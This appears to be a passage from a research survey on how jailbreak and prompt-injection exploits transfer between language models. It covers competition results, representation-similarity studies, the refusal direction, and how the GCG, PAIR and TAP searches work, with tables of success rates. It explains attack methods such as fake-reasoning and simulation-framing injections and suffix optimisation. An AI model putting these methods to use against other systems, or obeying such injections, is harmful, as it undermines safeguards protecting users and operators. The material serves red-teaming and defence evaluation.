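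These figures also depend on the rule that most attacks had to stay hidden from the user. When Opus carried out the harmful action during the competition, the attack also met this condition only 23.7% of the time, compared with about 53% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Counting the harmful action alone, participants succeeded on roughly 2% of attempts against Opus and 16% against Gemini, so the rate was about 8 times as high for Gemini instead of 17 times. Some of the attacks that "failed" on Opus in the transfer test may also have caused the harmful action without hiding it, which would still matter to a company worried about money leaving its account.

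### Why a pair of models needs two transfer rates

Testers should report the transfer rate between two models separately for each direction, with the number of exploits behind each rate. Exploits from Opus worked on Qwen3 VL at least 44% of the time, but exploits from Qwen worked on Opus 0% of the time. A single combined rate would not describe transfer in either direction. Averaging the two rates would give between 22% and 40%, and pooling all 320 exploits would give between 6% and 11%, because Qwen supplied most of them.

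Transfer rates in the two directions would differ somewhat even if the models' failures were unrelated. Suppose each prompt in a large pool has a 1% chance of breaking model A and, independently, a 20% chance of breaking model B. Then 20% of the exploits found on A will work on B, the same rate as for any prompt in the pool, while only 1% of the exploits found on B will work on A.

The competition results don't fit independence, under which a target would be equally vulnerable to exploits from every source. Exploits that broke Qwen also broke Claude Sonnet 4.5 1% of the time, while those that broke Opus did so at least 44% of the time. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that attacks strong enough to beat robust models use more basic weaknesses in how models follow instructions. The choice of behaviours could also account for part of the gap. Participants broke Opus on only 13 of the 37 behaviours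 in the scored rounds, and these may have been easy to obtain from any model. Comparing the Qwen and Opus exploits only on behaviours that appear in both sets would show how much of the gap remains.

The replay rates help to interpret the 0% transfer rate from Qwen to Opus. Dziemian and colleagues report that exploits from the Claude and GPT models worked again on their source model at least half the time, about as often as those from Qwen, Nova 1 Premier and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The Qwen exploits were therefore not mostly flukes, and their failure on Opus reflects a real difference between the models. If the replay rate for Opus exploits was near 50%, their 44% transfer rate is only slightly lower. On the models where their transfer rate reached 81%, they may well have worked better than on Opus.

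*Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) concludes that an attacker who cracks the most robust model can likely crack everything. That may be true of an attacker with many exploits to try, but the table does not show that any one exploit works on every model. If each exploit from Opus had an independent 60% chance of working on each of the 12 other original models, only 0.2% of them would break all 12. If instead the same exploits succeeded on every model, the share could be as high as 44%, because that is the lowest success rate in the row. To find the actual share, testers have to keep the results for each exploit and count how many models it broke.

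### Common strategies and near-identical attacks

Different exploits can also use the same strategy. Dziemian and colleagues used language models to sort the attempts into 27 overlapping strategies, such as inventing a reason for the harmful action or imitating a system message. Success rates ranged from 1.6% for emotional manipulation to 4.3% for inserting fake reasoning that the agent might take for its own. Fake reasoning was among the three most successful strategies in each of three groups: the GPT models, the Claude models and the open-weight models. In the transfer test, exploits that used it worked 27% of the time, compared with around 30% for the leading strategies.

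These differences are small, and attempts used four strategies on average, so it is hard to credit a success to any one strategy. Some participants also used the same strategy repeatedly, so its score depends heavily on their skill. A strategy working on several models does not show that they share an exploit, since two texts that use fake reasoning may have almost no sentences in common.

A search of the successful attacks found five families of near-identical texts. The largest contained 63 attacks, all written by one participant, and covered nine models and 21 of the 41 behaviours. The participant told the agent that it was in a simulation and presented their own instructions as coming from the simulation's controls.

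This family of attacks is good evidence that the nine models share a weakness, but it is not a joint exploit. The attacks differed by a few words, partly because each behaviour needs its own instructions, and the nine models are all those that at least one of the attacks broke. A transfer test would have to send identical text to each model. The family shows how little an attacker may need to change, which a test of unchanged exploits cannot measure.

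### Uneven effort and borrowed ideas

In an open competition, nobody controls how hard people try to break each model. The 50 most active participants accounted for about 88% of the activity, and everyone could switch freely between models and behaviours. The organisers hid the models' names to limit favouritism. Most models faced between 130 and 160 different attackers, and Dziemian and colleagues found no clear relationship between how often attacks on a model succeeded and how many people attacked it. They still warn that effort was uneven, and GPT-5.1 joined only for the final round.

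They also warn that participants could see what worked on one model and adapt it for another, which may have inflated the transfer rates. This matters most for the exploits from Opus. If a participant develops an attack on several weaker models and then adapts it to work on Opus, the organisers record it as an exploit from Opus. It is likely to work when they test it on the weaker models, because the participant built it from attacks that had already succeeded there. Some of the asymmetry could therefore come from the order in which people attacked the models. Testers can avoid this problem by searching for exploits on each source model separately, without sharing information between searches.

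Borrowing also means the exploits are not independent evidence. The organisers removed only exact duplicates, so the 44 exploits from Opus may represent far fewer ideas. Even if all 44 were unrelated, a transfer rate of 50% would have a margin of error of about 15 percentage points. Similarities among the exploits make the real margin wider.

Anyone who repeats the test with published exploits should check how the publishers chose them. Gray Swan released 95 successful attacks on Qwen3 VL, choosing ones that had not worked on any closed model because these were safer to publish. A tester who used this set to estimate transfer from Qwen to closed models would get a rate near zero, whatever the true rate.

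### What a low transfer rate shows

A low transfer rate shows that these exploits, found in this way, rarely work on that target. This is useful to a firm mainly worried about attackers who copy prompts that worked elsewhere. The result applies only to the model versions tested, with the same number of attempts and definition of success. If the replay rate was also low, the result shows even less, because the exploits rarely worked on the source model either.

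When an exploit fails on another model, that doesn't show that the model is hard to break. The exploits from Qwen failed on Opus, yet participants in the same competition broke Opus with other inputs.

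## Why an exploit carries over to one model and not another

A neural network turns its input into a list of numbers, called its internal representation, and computes its output from that list. Two models can represent the same prompt with very different numbers and still respond to it in the same way. An exploit that relies on how a model responds to text may therefore work on both, while one that relies on the particular numbers in one model may fail on the other.

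### A proof with two equivalent networks

Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, separate these cases with two networks that compute the same function. Network A turns an input *x* into a representation φ(*x*), a list of *H* numbers, and outputs the weighted sum

*f*(*x*) = *w* · φ(*x*),

where *w* is a list of *H* weights. Network B uses the representation *Q*⁻¹φ(*x*) and the weights *Q*ᵀ*w*, where *Q* is a rotation. The rotation cancels out, so B gives the same output as A for every input.

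For example, if *H* = 2 and the rotation is a quarter turn, A might represent an input as (3, 5) and output the first number, while B represents it as (−5, 3) and outputs the second, so both output 3.

An attack on the input changes *x*. Since A and B give the same output for every input, the attack transfers perfectly. An attack on the representation adds a list of numbers, δ, inside the network. Adding δ = (1, 0) to A's representation raises its output from 3 to 4, but adding it to B's gives (−4, 3), and B still outputs 3.

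Suppose that δ has length at most ε. The best attack on A points along *w* and raises the output by ε‖*w*‖. The same δ changes B's output by ε‖*w*‖ cos θ, where θ is the angle between *w* and *Qw*, so a fraction cos θ of the effect carries over. If the rotation is random, this fraction is as likely to be negative as positive, and its typical size is about √(2/(π*H*)). For *H* = 4,096, the representation size in many models with seven or eight billion parameters, that is 1.2%. By Gupta and colleagues' bound, the chance that a tenth or more of the effect carries over, with either sign, is less than three in a billion.

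Gupta and colleagues' set-up implies what would happen if the attacker searched again on B, although they do not consider this case. The best attack on B points along B's own weights, *Q*ᵀ*w*, and changes the output by ε‖*Q*ᵀ*w*‖. A rotation leaves lengths unchanged, so this equals ε‖*w*‖, the same change that the original search produced in A. In the two-number example, the new search finds (0, 1), which raises B's output from 3 to 4. A tester who measured only transfer would think B almost immune, although it is just as vulnerable as A.

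The equality depends on *Q* being a rotation. If *Q* also stretched the representation, B could be more or less vulnerable than A to attacks of the same length. The proof also assumes an attacker who can edit the numbers inside a network, which a chat user can't do. Two models that computed exactly the same function would share every text exploit, so if a text exploit doesn't transfer, the models must respond to text differently. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that real networks differ by more than a rotation. The proof therefore shows that two models can be equally vulnerable even when almost no exploits transfer between them, but not how often this happens.

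### Tests on real networks

Gupta and colleagues looked for the same contrast in trained networks, starting with ten image classifiers that differed only in their random seed. When they altered an image's pixels, the attack worked about as well, or slightly less well, on classifiers that weren't used to find it. Alterations at an inner layer mostly failed on other classifiers. The exceptions came mainly from the earliest layer they attacked, where the networks' representations may have diverged least. Searching against up to seven classifiers at once did not improve transfer.

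For language models, Gupta and colleagues used soft prompts. A soft prompt is a set of number lists placed before the user's request, where the model would normally have the numbers for words, and it need not match any text a person could type. They searched for soft prompts that made answers more harmful, running the search five times on each of eight open models, and tested the results on other models whose representations had the same size. Some soft prompts worked well on the model they came from, but hardly any made another model's answers more harmful. This resembles the derivation above, since one method could break several models with exploits that did not transfer. However, the search worked inconsistently even on the model it was run on, and Gupta and colleagues say this limits their conclusions.

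Soft prompts did transfer between closely related models. The researchers fine-tuned one three-billion-parameter Llama model on three different datasets and saved versions during training, for a total of 13 models. Many soft prompts worked as well on another version as on the one they were trained on. The versions also represented the same text as similar lists of numbers. The average cosine similarity of these lists (1 for the same direction, 0 for right angles) was above 0.9 between versions and below 0.05 between independently developed models.

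Gupta and colleagues built text suffixes on pairs of vision-language models, which accept images as well as text, and tried them on 14 others. The same suffix could succeed on every request with one model and on none with another. Suffixes tended to work better on models that shared a language model with the source models, while sharing an image component made little difference. Earlier researchers had failed to transfer image jailbreaks between vision-language models. Gupta and colleagues argue that these jailbreaks behave more like attacks on a model's representations, because each model converts images into numbers in its own way.

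The range from 0% to 100% matters to anyone comparing chat models. All of these suffixes attacked the input, so the distinction between input and representation attacks can't explain why a suffix transferred to one model and not another.

### Strength on the source and similarity to the target

Angell and colleagues looked for what predicts whether a jailbreak transfers between models. They applied 33 jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests, giving 10,329 inputs, and collected ten responses to each input from each of 20 open Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. A judge scored every response from 0 to 1 for how much harmful help it gave. An input's strength on a model was its average score, and its success was the highest of its ten scores. Both measures needed repeated responses because nearly one input in five received both the lowest and the highest possible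 score at least once.

The similarity between two models was measured using 10,000 harmless prompts. For each prompt, each model has a list of 100 neighbours, which are the other prompts it represents most similarly. The similarity is the number of neighbours that appear in both models' lists divided by the number that appear in either. If the models share 50 of their 100 neighbours for every prompt, the similarity is 50/150, or 0.33.

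Rotating a representation doesn't change any distances, so this measure would score networks A and B in the proof as identical. That score is right for predicting whether text exploits transfer, since any that work on one network also work on the other, but it would be badly misleading for soft prompts.

For each of the 380 ordered pairs of models, the researchers measured how well an input's strength on the source model predicted its success on the target. The score is the probability that an input which succeeded on the target was stronger on the source than one which failed. Pairs of very similar models always scored well, while scores for dissimilar pairs varied widely. The relationship between similarity and score was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

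This score measures how well strength on the source ranks the inputs, not how often they transfer, so it could be perfect even if only 1% of the inputs broke the target. Angell and colleagues also averaged the two directions for each pair of models, so their result can't explain the asymmetry in the 2026 injection competition, where exploits from Claude Opus 4.5 worked on Qwen but exploits from Qwen didn't work on Claude Opus 4.5.

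*AnchorRep* (Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues, 2026) found a more complicated pattern among 13 open models. With a different similarity measure, the rank correlation between similarity and the success of transferred GCG suffixes was 0.91 for pairs in the same family, but −0.34 for pairs from different families. The results may differ from those of Angell and colleagues because *AnchorRep* used the raw success rate, which depends heavily on how easy the target is to break, while Angell and colleagues removed that influence by comparing inputs on the same target. Either way, a firm should not assume that picking the least similar model from another developer will minimise transfer.

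### Making models more or less similar

A correlation doesn't show whether similarity causes transfer, so both teams tried changing the similarity. Angell and colleagues used distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another's answers. They trained a source model on a target's answers to harmless instructions, and on the source's own refusals of harmful ones to preserve its safety training. The training data did not include the target's answers to harmful requests. Similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42 in one of three pairs, and by 0.10 to 0.12 in the other two. In all three, strong exploits for the source then succeeded more often on the target, whether they came from the fixed set of inputs or were newly found on the distilled model.

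The distillation experiment is better evidence than the correlation because the researchers changed the source model and transfer changed with it. But it doesn't isolate the effect of similarity, because distillation also changes how the source model answers and which inputs count as strong on it. Transfer also did not rise in step with similarity during training, and the researchers tested only three pairs with a single training recipe.

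Wertheizer and colleagues instead trained each of five models to represent harmful prompts less like another model did, with further training terms to encourage refusal and preserve ordinary answers. They then tested each model with GCG suffixes from many other models. The success rate fell to 1.1% or less on all five. For a Mistral model, it had been 36% before this training.

One of their checks weakens the case that dissimilarity was responsible. When they removed only the term that pushed the representations apart, none of the transferred suffixes worked on the Mistral model. But the model also refused many more harmless prompts, an increase of 32 percentage points over the original model, compared with four for the full method. Separating the representations seems to have limited this side effect, but it wasn't necessary for stopping the exploits.

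A defended model could still be vulnerable despite low transfer. A fresh search with TAP, the tree-based method that rewrites prompts, broke the defended Llama 3 model on 42% of requests, compared with 50% before the defence. A buyer who saw only the 1.1% transfer rate would have missed this serious weakness. However, the transferred exploits came from GCG, so these results do not compare transfer and fresh search for the same method.

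### Common ancestry and common defences

Models can be similar because they started from the same trained weights. Chang and colleagues compared how often each prompt got past refusal on different small models. After correction for sampling noise, these rates correlated at 0.984 between two models built on the same pretraining run, 0.811 between models pretrained separately on the same data, and 0.779 between models pretrained on different data. Most of the drop came from pretraining separately rather than from changing the data.

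Even repeating a run with the same seed raised the correlation only to 0.844. The two runs start from the same weights and see the data in the same order, but small differences in the hardware's arithmetic make them diverge. Two models therefore need to share the trained network itself for an exploit to carry over. The choice of data accounted for 49% of the variation between models in how often they broke, compared with 32% for the pretraining run.

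The run also affected which attack looked best. Of 91 attack templates, the most successful was the same for both models in 67% of pairs built from the same run, but in only 27% of pairs built from separate runs.

*Black-Box Adversarial Patch Attacks on VLAs via Ancestor VLM Exploitation* (2026) reports a similar pattern for OpenVLA, a model that controls robots. Image patches tuned on the model OpenVLA descends from cut OpenVLA's task success rate to between 33% and 41%. Patches tuned on a model that shares only OpenVLA's language component left the rate at 44% to 45%. Patches tuned on a model that shares neither its language nor its image component did little more than random patches.

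Separately built models can also become alike because their developers defend them in the same way. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) examines image classifiers hardened by adversarial training, which means training a model on attacks against it. The hardened classifiers were sensitive to similar parts of an image even when their architectures differed, and a simple attack transferred better among them than among ordinary classifiers or between the two groups. Chat models may behave differently, but the result is a reason not to assume that hardening every model in a system makes their remaining weaknesses more independent.

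Two products from different companies may both be fine-tuned versions of the same open model. Evidence from small models suggests that most exploits that work on one would also work on the other, so a firm choosing models has reason to ask which base model each product uses.

### The refusal direction

Similarity between models says little about what an exploit does once it reaches one of them. Part of the answer for suffix attacks involves the refusal direction, which researchers find by comparing a model's representations of harmful and harmless prompts:

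*v* = (average over harmful prompts) − (average over harmless prompts).

Arditi and colleagues showed in 2024 that adding the vector *v* to a model's representation makes it refuse harmless requests, while removing it makes the model comply with harmful ones. These interventions show that *v* influences refusal and is not just correlated with it.

Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, generated 10,000 GCG suffixes on each of four open models, 100 for each of 100 requests. They then tried each suffix on the requests it had not been built for and related its success to three properties:

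- **Refusal connectivity:** how strongly the request alone activates the refusal direction, *a* · *v*, where *a* is the model's representation of the request.
- **Suffix push:** how far the suffix moves the representation away from refusal, *a* · *v* − *a*′ · *v*, where *a*′ is the representation with the suffix added.
- **Orthogonal shift:** how far the suffix moves the representation in directions at right angles to *v*.

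The table gives each property's effect when all three are considered together. A positive number means that a higher value goes with more success.

| | Qwen 2.5 3B | Vicuna 13B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal connectivity | −1.29 | −4.85 | −1.38 | −0.18 (not significant) |
| Suffix push | 3.05 | 3.45 | 3.61 | 1.06 |
| Orthogonal shift | 0.29 | −0.78 | −0.28 | 0.53 |

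These are changes in the log-odds of success for a one-standard-deviation increase. With the other properties at their averages, such an increase in suffix push multiplies the odds of success by about 3 on Llama 3.2 and 37 on Llama 2. The effect of the orthogonal shift changes sign between models. Similarity in meaning between two requests only weakly predicted whether the same suffix worked on both.

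All of this concerns transfer between requests on the same model. For transfer between models, Ball and colleagues analysed only Llama 3.2 and Qwen. Suffixes from Llama 3.2, the harder model to break, transferred better to Qwen than Qwen's did to Llama 3.2. For transfer to Qwen, a stronger push was again associated with more success. For transfer to Llama 3.2, so few suffixes worked that the analysis found no significant effects.

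Suffix push describes how a suffix works on a model, but it doesn't explain why text tuned on Llama 3.2 should also push Qwen's representation away from refusal. The similarity that Angell and colleagues measured is one possible explanation. If two models represent requests in similar ways, text that makes one represent a harmful request as harmless may do the same to the other. Neither team tested this link directly.

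Treating refusal as a single direction is a simplification. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) finds sets of up to five independent directions whose combinations all control refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 categories of refusal and finds that their directions typically have a cosine similarity of only 0.4 to 0.6. Some of what Ball and colleagues count as orthogonal shift may therefore be movement along other refusal directions, which could partly explain why its effect is inconsistent.

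### Changing the search to target refusal

If moving away from refusal causes transfer, a search that aims for this movement should produce exploits that transfer better. Ball and colleagues tried this on Llama 3.2 and measured success across requests. The best setting raised the success rate from 1.4% to 2.1%, but stronger settings lowered it to below 1.4%.

Huang, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Stronger Universal and Transferable Attacks by Suppressing Refusals*, found much larger gains in transfer between models. They searched for suffixes on Llama 3, then tested each one on other models with the request it was built for. Adding refusal suppression to GCG raised the success rate from 12% to 82% on Vicuna and from 8% to 90% on one Mistral model, but only from 0% to 8% on Llama 2.

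These rates include suffixes that failed on Llama 3 itself. Success there rose from 2% to 58%, so the new suffixes may have transferred better partly because many more of them worked in the first place. The new search also aimed for a different response, although this change made a fairly small difference on Llama 3. The experiment shows that a search directed against refusal finds exploits that transfer better, but not how much of the gain comes from the refusal direction alone.

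### Strong and weak suffixes from one method

Suffixes from the same method vary widely in how many requests they work on. In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) ran GCG 1,200 times on Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, building each suffix for a single request. They tested the suffixes on 741 requests. Most worked on more than 2% of them, and the strongest worked on between 20% and 60%.

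Huang and colleagues found that fewer than 10% of suffixes worked broadly across requests and models. On Llama 2, suffixes succeeded 34% of the time when each was tried only on the request it was built for, while the single best suffix succeeded on 88% of the 50 requests. The 88% is somewhat inflated because they chose the best suffix using the same 50 requests. Some of the variation between suffixes was luck, since GCG produced suffixes of very different strength when they restarted it with new random seeds, but some requests also consistently led to stronger suffixes.

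A transfer test based on a few suffixes can miss the ones that transfer widely. If one suffix in 20 does, a tester who tries ten has a 60% chance of including none of them. An attacker who can generate hundreds and keep the best will almost certainly find some.

Ben-Tov and colleagues traced the difference to the model's processing just before it starts its answer. Chat software inserts fixed markers between the user's message and the response, and successful suffixes influence the model's processing at these markers far more than the harmful request does. When the researchers blocked the flow of information from the suffix to the markers, almost every attack failed. When they copied the internal activity at the markers from a successful attack into a failed attack on the same request, most of the failed attacks succeeded.

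Weakening the strongest flows of information into the markers made attacks less successful on three models from different developers. Attacks that had succeeded 60% of the time succeeded only 9% of the time on Gemma 2, 16% on Qwen 2.5 and 24% on Llama 3.1. GCG therefore appears to depend on the same kind of weakness in all three, which would help explain how one method can break separately trained models. But a suffix found on one of them won't necessarily work on another.

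### From small open models to commercial ones

Most of this evidence comes from small models, because researchers need access to a model's weights and enough computing power to run many searches. Chang and colleagues used models of at most one billion parameters, and Ball and colleagues used models of up to 13 billion. Angell and colleagues measured the correlation in models of up to 70 billion, but their largest distilled model had 14 billion. Outsiders can't repeat these measurements on the current Claude, GPT or Gemini models because their developers don't release the weights.

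Researchers have observed transfer to commercial models. Huang and colleagues used refusal suppression with a search method other than GCG to build a suffix on Llama 3, and it worked on 76% of requests to GPT-4o. This result does not show what happened inside GPT-4o. GPT-4o is also an old model now, and newer models may represent refusal differently, especially where developers reward safe partial answers, as OpenAI has done since GPT-5.

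The refusal direction is also unlikely to explain much of what happened in the 2026 injection competition, because refusal training has little to do with ordinary tasks such as marking an email as read. An explanation of why injections transfer would have to cover what determines whose instructions a model follows, which none of these experiments measured.

Gupta et al. and Angell et al. both discuss the hypothesis that models represent the world in increasingly similar ways as they improve. If the hypothesis is true, exploits might transfer more easily between future models, even those from rival companies. But in the competition, the exploits from Qwen3 VL, a model with 235 billion parameters, all failed on Claude Opus 4.5, which gives some reason to doubt this.

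## Rerunning the same attack method on each model

To find out whether two models are susceptible to the same attack method, testers run a new search on each model and record the rerun success rate, the share of behaviours on which the search succeeds. This takes more queries than a transfer test. Testers must also decide what counts as "the same method", which can mean anything from one fixed program to a team of experts who may try any approach. A transfer test avoids this problem because two exploits are the same if their text is the same.

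### How GCG, PAIR and TAP search

Most automated attacks on language models follow the same loop. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) divides it into four steps: propose candidate inputs, score them against the target, select the promising ones, and use those to update the next proposals. GCG, PAIR and TAP all fit this description.

GCG looks for a suffix of about 20 tokens (the words and word fragments that a model reads) to add to a harmful request. It scores a suffix by how likely the model is to begin its answer by agreeing. If *x* is the request, *s* the suffix and *y* an agreeable opening, GCG tries to minimise the loss

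*L*(*s*) = −log *p*(*y* | *x*, *s*).

Each round has three steps:

1. Use the model's weights to calculate the gradient of the loss, which estimates which replacement tokens at each position would lower it most.
2. Make 512 copies of the suffix and change one token in each, choosing at random among the promising replacements.
3. Run the model on all 512 copies and keep the one with the lowest loss.

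A judge still has to read the full answer at the end, because a model can begin by agreeing and then give no harmful help.

PAIR replaces the gradient with an attacker model. The attacker model writes a whole prompt, the target answers it, and a judge decides whether the attack worked. If the attack failed, the attacker model receives the answer and the verdict, writes a short assessment of what to change, and writes a new prompt. The target never receives the earlier attempts. Chao and colleagues run many short conversations because most successes came in the first or second round and the attacker model tended to repeat itself in very long ones.

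TAP turns PAIR's single line of attempts into a tree. In each round, the attacker model writes four variants of every prompt the search has kept. An evaluator model discards variants that are no longer requests for the original behaviour, and the target answers the rest. The evaluator scores each answer from 1 to 10, and a 10 ends the search. Otherwise, the ten best prompts go into the next round. With at most ten rounds, the search sends the target at most 400 queries (10 prompts × 4 variants × 10 rounds). PAIR is the special case with one variant per round and no discarding.

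| | GCG | PAIR | TAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | The model's weights | Prompts and replies | Prompts and replies |
| What the search changes | A suffix | The whole prompt | The whole prompt |
| What guides it | Probability of an agreeable opening | A judge's verdict | A score from 1 to 10 |
| Usual query limit per behaviour | About 256,000 | 90 | 400 |
| Reported cost per behaviour | 1.8 hours on a data-centre GPU | 34 seconds and 3 cents on a small open model | Under $3 on commercial models |

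Small changes to an attack method can greatly change how often it succeeds. Mehrotra and colleagues found that TAP succeeded on 84% of requests to GPT-4 Turbo. Without branching, it succeeded on 48%, even though they repeated that version 40 times and counted a request as a success if any repeat worked.

### Transfer and fresh search in the same study

Mehrotra and colleagues also tested transfer, so the two kinds of shared vulnerability can be compared for one method. They ran TAP against Vicuna on 50 harmful requests, and it succeeded on 49. They then tried those 49 exploits unchanged on other models, and also ran TAP from scratch on each model. All of these models are now obsolete.

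| Target | TAP exploits from Vicuna that worked | Requests on which a fresh TAP search worked |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 11 of 49 (22%) | 76% |
| GPT-4 | 7 of 49 (14%) | 90% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 16 of 49 (33%) | 84% |
| GPT-4o | 20 of 49 (41%) | 94% |
| PaLM 2 | 12 of 49 (24%) | 98% |
| Gemini Pro | 27 of 49 (55%) | 96% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 4 of 49 (8%) | 60% |
| Llama 2 7B | 0 of 49 (0%) | 4% |

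Fresh searches succeeded against GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Vicuna on most requests, although GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus would look very different from Vicuna if judged by transfer rates alone.

The two columns have different denominators. The transfer rate is a share of the exploits that worked on Vicuna, and the rerun success rate is a share of all 50 requests. The difference hardly matters here, because TAP broke Vicuna on nearly every request, but it can be misleading when the source model is harder to break. PAIR found only 22 exploits on GPT-4 Turbo, and seven of them worked on Claude 3 Opus. That transfer rate of 32% looks better than the 24% that a fresh PAIR search achieved on Opus, but the seven exploits cover only 14% of all 50 requests. Mehrotra and colleagues suggest that PAIR may have succeeded only on requests that any model can easily be made to answer. Testers can avoid the problem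 by reporting both results as a share of the same list of requests, and counting a request as a transfer failure if the source search found no exploit for it.

The number of attempts also differed. Each transferred exploit was a single prompt, while the fresh search sent an average of 29 prompts per request to GPT-4 and 116 to Opus. Some of the gap between 14% and 90% may therefore come from more attempts rather than from tailoring the attack to the target. To separate the two effects, testers could collect about 30 exploits per request on Vicuna and try them all on GPT-4. The transfer test also counted an exploit if the judge rated it a success in any of ten readings, which could only raise the transfer rate, narrowing the gap.

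Chao and colleagues ran the same comparison for PAIR with 100 behaviours. PAIR broke Vicuna on 88 of them, so their transfer rates can be converted into numbers of behaviours:

| Target | Transfer rate from Vicuna | Behaviours obtained by transfer, of 100 | Behaviours obtained by fresh search, of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 52% | 46 | 51 |
| GPT-4 | 27% | 24 | 48 |
| Gemini Pro | 25% | 22 | 73 |
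| Llama 2 | 1% | 1 | 4 |
| Claude 1 | 1% | 1 | 3 |
| Claude 2 | 0% | 0 | 0 |

Rerunning the search more than tripled the number of behaviours obtained from Gemini Pro but hardly increased it for GPT-3.5. A low transfer rate therefore understates some models' vulnerability much more than others'.

The difference between transferring an exploit and rerunning the attack method is largest for GCG. Mehrotra and colleagues report that none of 50 GCG exploits developed on Vicuna worked on Llama 2, while GCG run directly on Llama 2 succeeded on 54% of the same requests.

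High rerun success rates are still weak evidence about whether two models fail independently. If TAP breaks GPT-4 on 90% of requests and Claude 3 Opus on 60%, it must break both on between 50% and 60% of requests. If the failures were independent, it would break both on 54%. Whatever the correlation, an attacker who can search each model separately will get both models to comply with at least half the requests.

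### Models that a fixed method did not break

The results from 2023 and 2024 don't support the claim that one method breaks every model. PAIR succeeded on only four of 100 behaviours with Llama 2 and on none with Claude 2, though its true success rate on Claude 2 could be as high as 3% at 95% confidence. TAP succeeded on two of 50 requests with Llama 2, so whether it "broke" every model in the table depends on whether two successes are enough.

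GCG succeeded far more often on Llama 2, so the model was not simply strong. GCG had the model's weights and many more queries, and the comparison doesn't show which of these advantages mattered. The 54% is not a stable property of Llama 2, since GCG succeeded only 2% of the time on the list of 100 behaviours with Llama Guard as the judge. The query budget behind the 54% is also unclear. Chao and colleagues, who reported the result first, give 5,120 queries per success, while Mehrotra and colleagues give about 256,000 for the same result.

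Two teams can also get different results from the same method. On the same 50 requests to Llama 2, PAIR succeeded 10% of the time for Chao and colleagues and never for Mehrotra and colleagues. Mehrotra and colleagues suggest that such differences may come from chance in the attacker model's prompts or from changes over time in the target or the judge. Llama 2's weights are public and fixed, so chance or a change in the judge is more likely here.

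The models also ran under different instructions, because Chao and colleagues gave each one its default system prompt (the standing instructions a developer places before the conversation). Llama 2's was a long paragraph about safety, the GPT models had one sentence about being helpful, and the Claude models had none. Llama 2's low rate therefore reflects both the model and its system prompt.

More recent models show the same unevenness. *Not All Turns Matter* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of PAIR limited to five rounds on 159 requests. It succeeded on 35% of them with both Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, but on only 3% with gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. The paper also tested X-Teaming, an attack that spreads a harmful request over several turns of conversation. It succeeded 47% of the time on Qwen, 38% on Llama and 36% on gpt-oss. PAIR succeeded about eleven times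 as often on Llama as on gpt-oss, while X-Teaming succeeded nearly equally often on both, so a test with one method can exaggerate how different two models are.

### One toolkit on four frontier models

In July 2026, the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI published results for current commercial models in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*. The group broke known jailbreaks down into building blocks, wrote a program to recombine them, and ran several hundred thousand of the resulting prompts on four models under the same conditions. The harmful requests were for help with chemical, biological and cyber attacks, and other dangers. A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on more than three-quarters of the requests in one domain. FAR.AI then estimated how much an attacker using this toolkit would have to spend to find one.

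| Model | Universal jailbreaks found | Estimated cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | Hundreds on the two weaker models | $58 for one that worked in every domain, $24 for cyber alone |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Hundreds on the two weaker models | Under $300 |
| Claude Fable 5 | None | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | Over $14,000 |

This is better evidence than the older comparisons for choosing between models, because the toolkit and conditions were the same for all four. It is also good evidence against the claim that any one method breaks every model, since the toolkit broke two models cheaply but did not break the other two at a cost more than 240 times Grok's.

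For the last two rows, the test used roughly 1,500 combinations, according to *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast interview with FAR.AI's Adam Gleave. Some were random, and for others an expert favoured techniques that seemed likely to work. Suppose that a share *q* of all possible combinations are universal jailbreaks and that testing one costs *c*. An attacker who tries combinations at random spends *c*/*q* on average to find one that works. If all 1,500 combinations were random and none worked, *q* could still be as high as one in 500 at 95% confidence. The $14,000 is therefore a lower limit set by the size of the test, and the true cost could be much higher.

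The definition of success also excludes attacks that aren't universal, such as one that worked on 70% of the biological requests, so Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol could still share many exploits. The totals for Grok and Gemini don't show whether the same combinations broke both. A record of which combinations worked on each model would show this, and would also serve as a transfer test.

FAR.AI calls its figures optimistic because it assumed an attacker who makes little effort. For some models, expertise raised the number of universal jailbreaks tenfold. Gleave describes the test as deliberately easier than an adaptive one, in which the attacker reads each refusal and revises the attack.

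### Attacks tuned to each target

Nasr and colleagues tested how 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections hold up when attackers can adapt. For each defence, they chose the attack that seemed most likely to succeed. The options were gradient-based attacks, reinforcement learning, an evolutionary search in which a model rewrites the best prompts, and a competition with more than 500 people. They did not tightly limit computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how hard that would be.

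The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. As few as 1% of a fixed set of attacks had succeeded against spotlighting and prompt sandwiching, two ways of reminding a model which text comes from the user, but the tuned search succeeded against both more than 95% of the time. Against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to ignore injected instructions, the success rate rose from 2% to 96%.

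These results are compatible with FAR.AI's, because FAR.AI held the attack constant to compare models, while Nasr and colleagues changed the attack to break each defence. They warn that their numbers can't be used to rank the defences, which they tested on different benchmarks. They didn't attack Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, the two strongest models in FAR.AI's tests, but their results are a reason not to treat either model as safe from an attacker who adapts.

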